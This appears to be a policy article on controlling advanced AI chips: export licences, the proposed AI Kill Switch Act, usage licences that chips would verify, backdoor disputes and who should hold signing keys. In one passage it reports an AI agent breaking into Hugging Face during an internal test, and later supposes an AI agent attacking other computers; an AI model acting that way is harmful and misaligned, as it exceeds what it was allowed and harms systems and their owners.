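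Governments already have strong powers over the companies that sell and buy chips. US law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard. In mid-November 2026, the department began requiring a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An export licence permits a company to ship goods and is never checked by the chip, whereas a chip would check the usage licences that researchers have proposed.

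Commerce can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to that company. On 23 November, it added seven South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. The listing makes it harder for these companies to buy more chips, but any they already have will keep working.

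The Commerce Department's power over rented chips is less settled. Some Chinese companies use restricted GPUs by renting them in other countries, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate this. NVIDIA has agreed to follow the department's new rules on remote access and has asked Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

The European Union's AI Act also works through companies. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the Act's stricter requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These requirements fall on the model's developer, and the rule does not make chips stop at the threshold.

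The closest American proposal to an ordered throttle is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, as James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

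- The system must have cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers it to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies must keep the ability to stop their systems and must report serious incidents within 15 days.
- DHS consults the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before giving an order.
- Defying an emergency order costs up to $20 million a day.

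The order would go to the company, which could presumably comply by capping power, locking clocks or refusing requests. The bill might also miss some of the incidents that worry its sponsors. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that agent was in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The bill was still in committee in late November.

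None of the existing powers described here expressly authorises a government to order a hardware throttle. A government might try to use a broader emergency law instead, and a company could challenge that in court.

A government might instead order the vendor to sign firmware with a lower limit. In 2016, the FBI insisted that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple contested the demand. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute. Bernabei and colleagues note that this left open whether the government can force a company to comply with such a demand. An order to NVIDIA would raise a similar question.

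### Foster's licence and the industry's objections

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's account of an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review.

The plan Foster announced in November 2026 left the important choices open. "Before connecting" could mean before the chip starts work or only before it joins a network. If the check applied only to networked chips, an owner could avoid it by staying offline. A bill would also have to settle who issues the licences, how long they last and whether an unlicensed chip slows down or stops.

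The bill would be harder to get through Congress than the Chip Security Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but a president could veto a separate licensing bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

The industry already objects to the milder location checks. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review before any law. In March 2026, the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other objections concern lost sales abroad and data centres with no outside network connection.

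Foster gives a different account of what NVIDIA's engineers think. He says that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

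Other evidence suggests that location checks are feasible. Engineers have demonstrated them on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that checks around the world would need 100 to 500 extra servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips. NVIDIA now plans to make some of its customers use a tool of this kind. It is now hard to argue that the technology can't work, though nobody has shown that it works on every exported chip or against a determined smuggler.

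The case for more testing is much stronger for Foster's licence than for location checks. A failed location check leaves a missing report for someone to investigate, but a failed licence check stops a working chip, and a firmware mistake could stop customers' work everywhere at once.

### Backdoors, kill switches and location checks

In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator asked NVIDIA whether its chips could contain backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. Transformer links the Chinese concern to the American tracking bill. NVIDIA denied the accusation, and neither Transformer nor TRT World reports any evidence of such a backdoor.

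NVIDIA's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It distinguishes software features that the user controls from backdoors in the hardware. By this standard, a power cap set by the operator is acceptable, but a switch that someone else controls is not. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason for this position. Foreign customers who suspect that Washington can watch or stop their chips may buy from China's Huawei instead, even though its chips trail NVIDIA's in quality.

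Part of NVIDIA's case is about security and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An operator can protect its own BMCs, but it can do little to secure a remote switch whose key someone else holds. Every customer, including those that had done nothing wrong, would depend on the key-holder to keep that key safe.

CAIS Action Fund agrees with NVIDIA in opposing kill switches but argues that location checks are different. It defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access and a kill switch as a way to deactivate a GPU remotely. Software that only measures a signal's delay is neither. It can't read a customer's data or change a chip's speed, and it can locate the chip only to within about 50 miles. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the government when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

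The fund also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages. The government abandoned it after a fierce public reaction. The Clipper Chip used secret algorithms and needed new hardware, whereas location checks could be open and be delivered as a software update.

This distinction accurately describes what the software does, but later updates matter to a suspicious buyer too. Location checks rely on an identity key inside the chip and on attestation. Petrie's firmware licence would also need to identify each chip, and could use attestation. Once location checks worked on every exported chip, less would be left to build for a licence scheme. Buyers can read the code of NVIDIA's open-source agent, but they can't replace the signed firmware beneath it with their own version.

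NVIDIA could already change that firmware without a tracking law, however, so buyers would still depend on the company if the Chip Security Act were rejected. The Act would add a legal duty to report and set a political precedent. Whether that precedent leads to a kill switch depends on later laws, such as the one Foster is planning.

### The case for remote enforcement

Supporters of a licence argue that finding a chip after it has been smuggled is too late. Smugglers typically import GPUs legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. By the time an investigator arrives, the shell company may have disappeared. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has few staff for this work. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended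 up in China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times.

A location check might show that 10,000 GPUs had been moved to another country, but a government would need that country's help to get them back. If the GPUs needed a usage licence to run, the issuer could stop them by not renewing it. Smugglers would know this in advance, so a chip that would stop within a month should sell for much less than one that would run for years.

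The same reasoning applies to chips that never move. A location check can confirm that a server is still in Singapore while a banned company rents it from abroad. A licence wouldn't identify the tenant either, but the issuer could use it to penalise an operator that kept renting to banned customers, even if the operator's own government refused to act.

Another argument is that more control would allow more trade. An early text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, suggests that better detection of smuggling would permit more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. A licence could extend this argument, since a seller would risk less by exporting a chip it could later stop. Buyers might not see this as a benefit, because they would have access to more chips but less assurance that the chips would keep running.

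The case for remote control is stronger for some purposes than others. Expiring licences work well against smuggling because a smuggled chip loses most of its value even if the licence takes a few weeks to run out. If an AI agent is attacking other computers, its chips have to be limited within minutes. That would take very short licences or a direct command, and both carry more risk if something goes wrong with the keys.

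### What a thief could do with the key

The issuer uses the licence key to sign permission for chips to run. A thief who stole it could therefore use it only to keep chips running that the issuer wanted to stop, not to switch off data centres. Other keys carry different risks.

| Key | What a thief could do | What the rightful holder could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence key | Let unauthorised chips run | Stop chips by refusing to renew their licences |
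| Command key | Slow or stop every chip that receives the command | The same |
| Firmware key | Sign firmware that adds or removes a limit, then try to get it installed | The same, through ordinary updates |

Ma and Forzani's throttling circuits would accept signed commands from outside, so anyone with the command key could halt many data centres in seconds by sending a command to every connected chip. If someone stole the key and stopped a hypothetical one million 700-watt GPUs at once, electricity demand would fall by up to 700 megawatts, which could disturb the power grid as well as the customers' work.

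Chip owners already face the risk that someone will steal a firmware signing key, because vendors sign their firmware. The thief would still have to get false firmware onto the servers by breaking into them or deceiving their operators. This extra step takes time and gives people a chance to notice the attack.

Losing the private key that signs licences may be worse than having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, or a fault locked the issuer out, nobody could renew a licence, and all the chips would stop as their current licences expired. If firmware checks the licences, the vendor could send out an update with a new public key. Petrie's security blocks have the public key in their wiring, so their chips would never run again. Backup copies of the private key protect against this, but each extra copy could also be stolen.

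A rightful holder of the power to refuse licence renewals could also abuse it. A government might threaten to let an ally's licences lapse during a trade dispute, or a vendor might do the same to a customer that had started buying a competitor's chips. Longer licences reduce this risk by giving the victim time to object. With seven-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, about 14% of the chips would stop in the first day, and a court might act before the rest did. The same delay makes such licences a poor way to stop chips in an emergency.

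Designers could also restrict what a command key can do. A command might lower the clock to a fixed minimum but never stop the chip, and it might expire after an hour unless a second key-holder confirmed it. Someone who stole a key could then cause an hour of slow service, which is much less harmful than a shutdown.

### Vendor, government or several parties

The vendor would be the easiest key-holder to set up. NVIDIA already signs firmware, knows which chips it has made and runs servers that communicate with more than 100,000 of them. But it earns money from every chip it sells, including those that later reach smugglers, and refusing a licence would anger a customer. Intel's experience with On Demand suggests a vendor may also abandon an unpopular lock. NVIDIA's key would cover only its own chips, so Google, AMD and others would need their own keys.

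A vendor isn't independent of its government. NVIDIA is an American company, and a foreign customer would have to assume that the US government could pressure it. Leaving the key with NVIDIA might therefore do little to reassure that customer.

A single government would have clearer authority. It could set rules for refusing a licence, courts and lawmakers could hold it to them, and it would cover every vendor in its jurisdiction. But government policy changes. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A year later, leaders of both parties in Congress wanted tighter limits. A data centre that depended on monthly licences would be exposed to such changes for as long as it used the chips. Both parties also consider the agency that would probably issue the licences short of experts.

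Other countries might refuse such chips. Bernabei and colleagues cite a French government commission that criticised an earlier American order on AI for reinforcing American dominance. A licence that only Washington could renew would make that criticism much stronger and give other countries more reason to fund their own chips.

Requiring signatures from several parties reduces both theft and abuse, though the choice of rule matters. Suppose each of three signers has a 5% chance in a given year of losing its key to a thief, and a separate 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign. If these events are independent, the yearly risks are:

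| Signatures required | Thieves could issue licences | Wrongful refusals could stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three signatures is the only rule that keeps both risks below 1%. The benefit depends on the signers being independent. Three allied governments might refuse together, and three companies that stored their keys in the same product could lose them through the same flaw.

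An international arrangement would also take time. Bernabei and colleagues discuss a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Serious talks on that agency began seven years after the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946. Negotiating its statute took three more years, and the statute took effect a year later. If work on an agreement for AI chips began in 2027 and took as long, the agreement would take effect in 2038, and several generations of chips would have been replaced by then.

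A single country could divide the key much sooner, because it would need a law but no treaty. The vendor, a regulator and a court could each hold one share, with any two able to renew a licence. Neither the regulator nor the vendor could then shut down data centres on its own. Foreign customers would still have reason to worry, because all three key-holders would be subject to the same country's laws.
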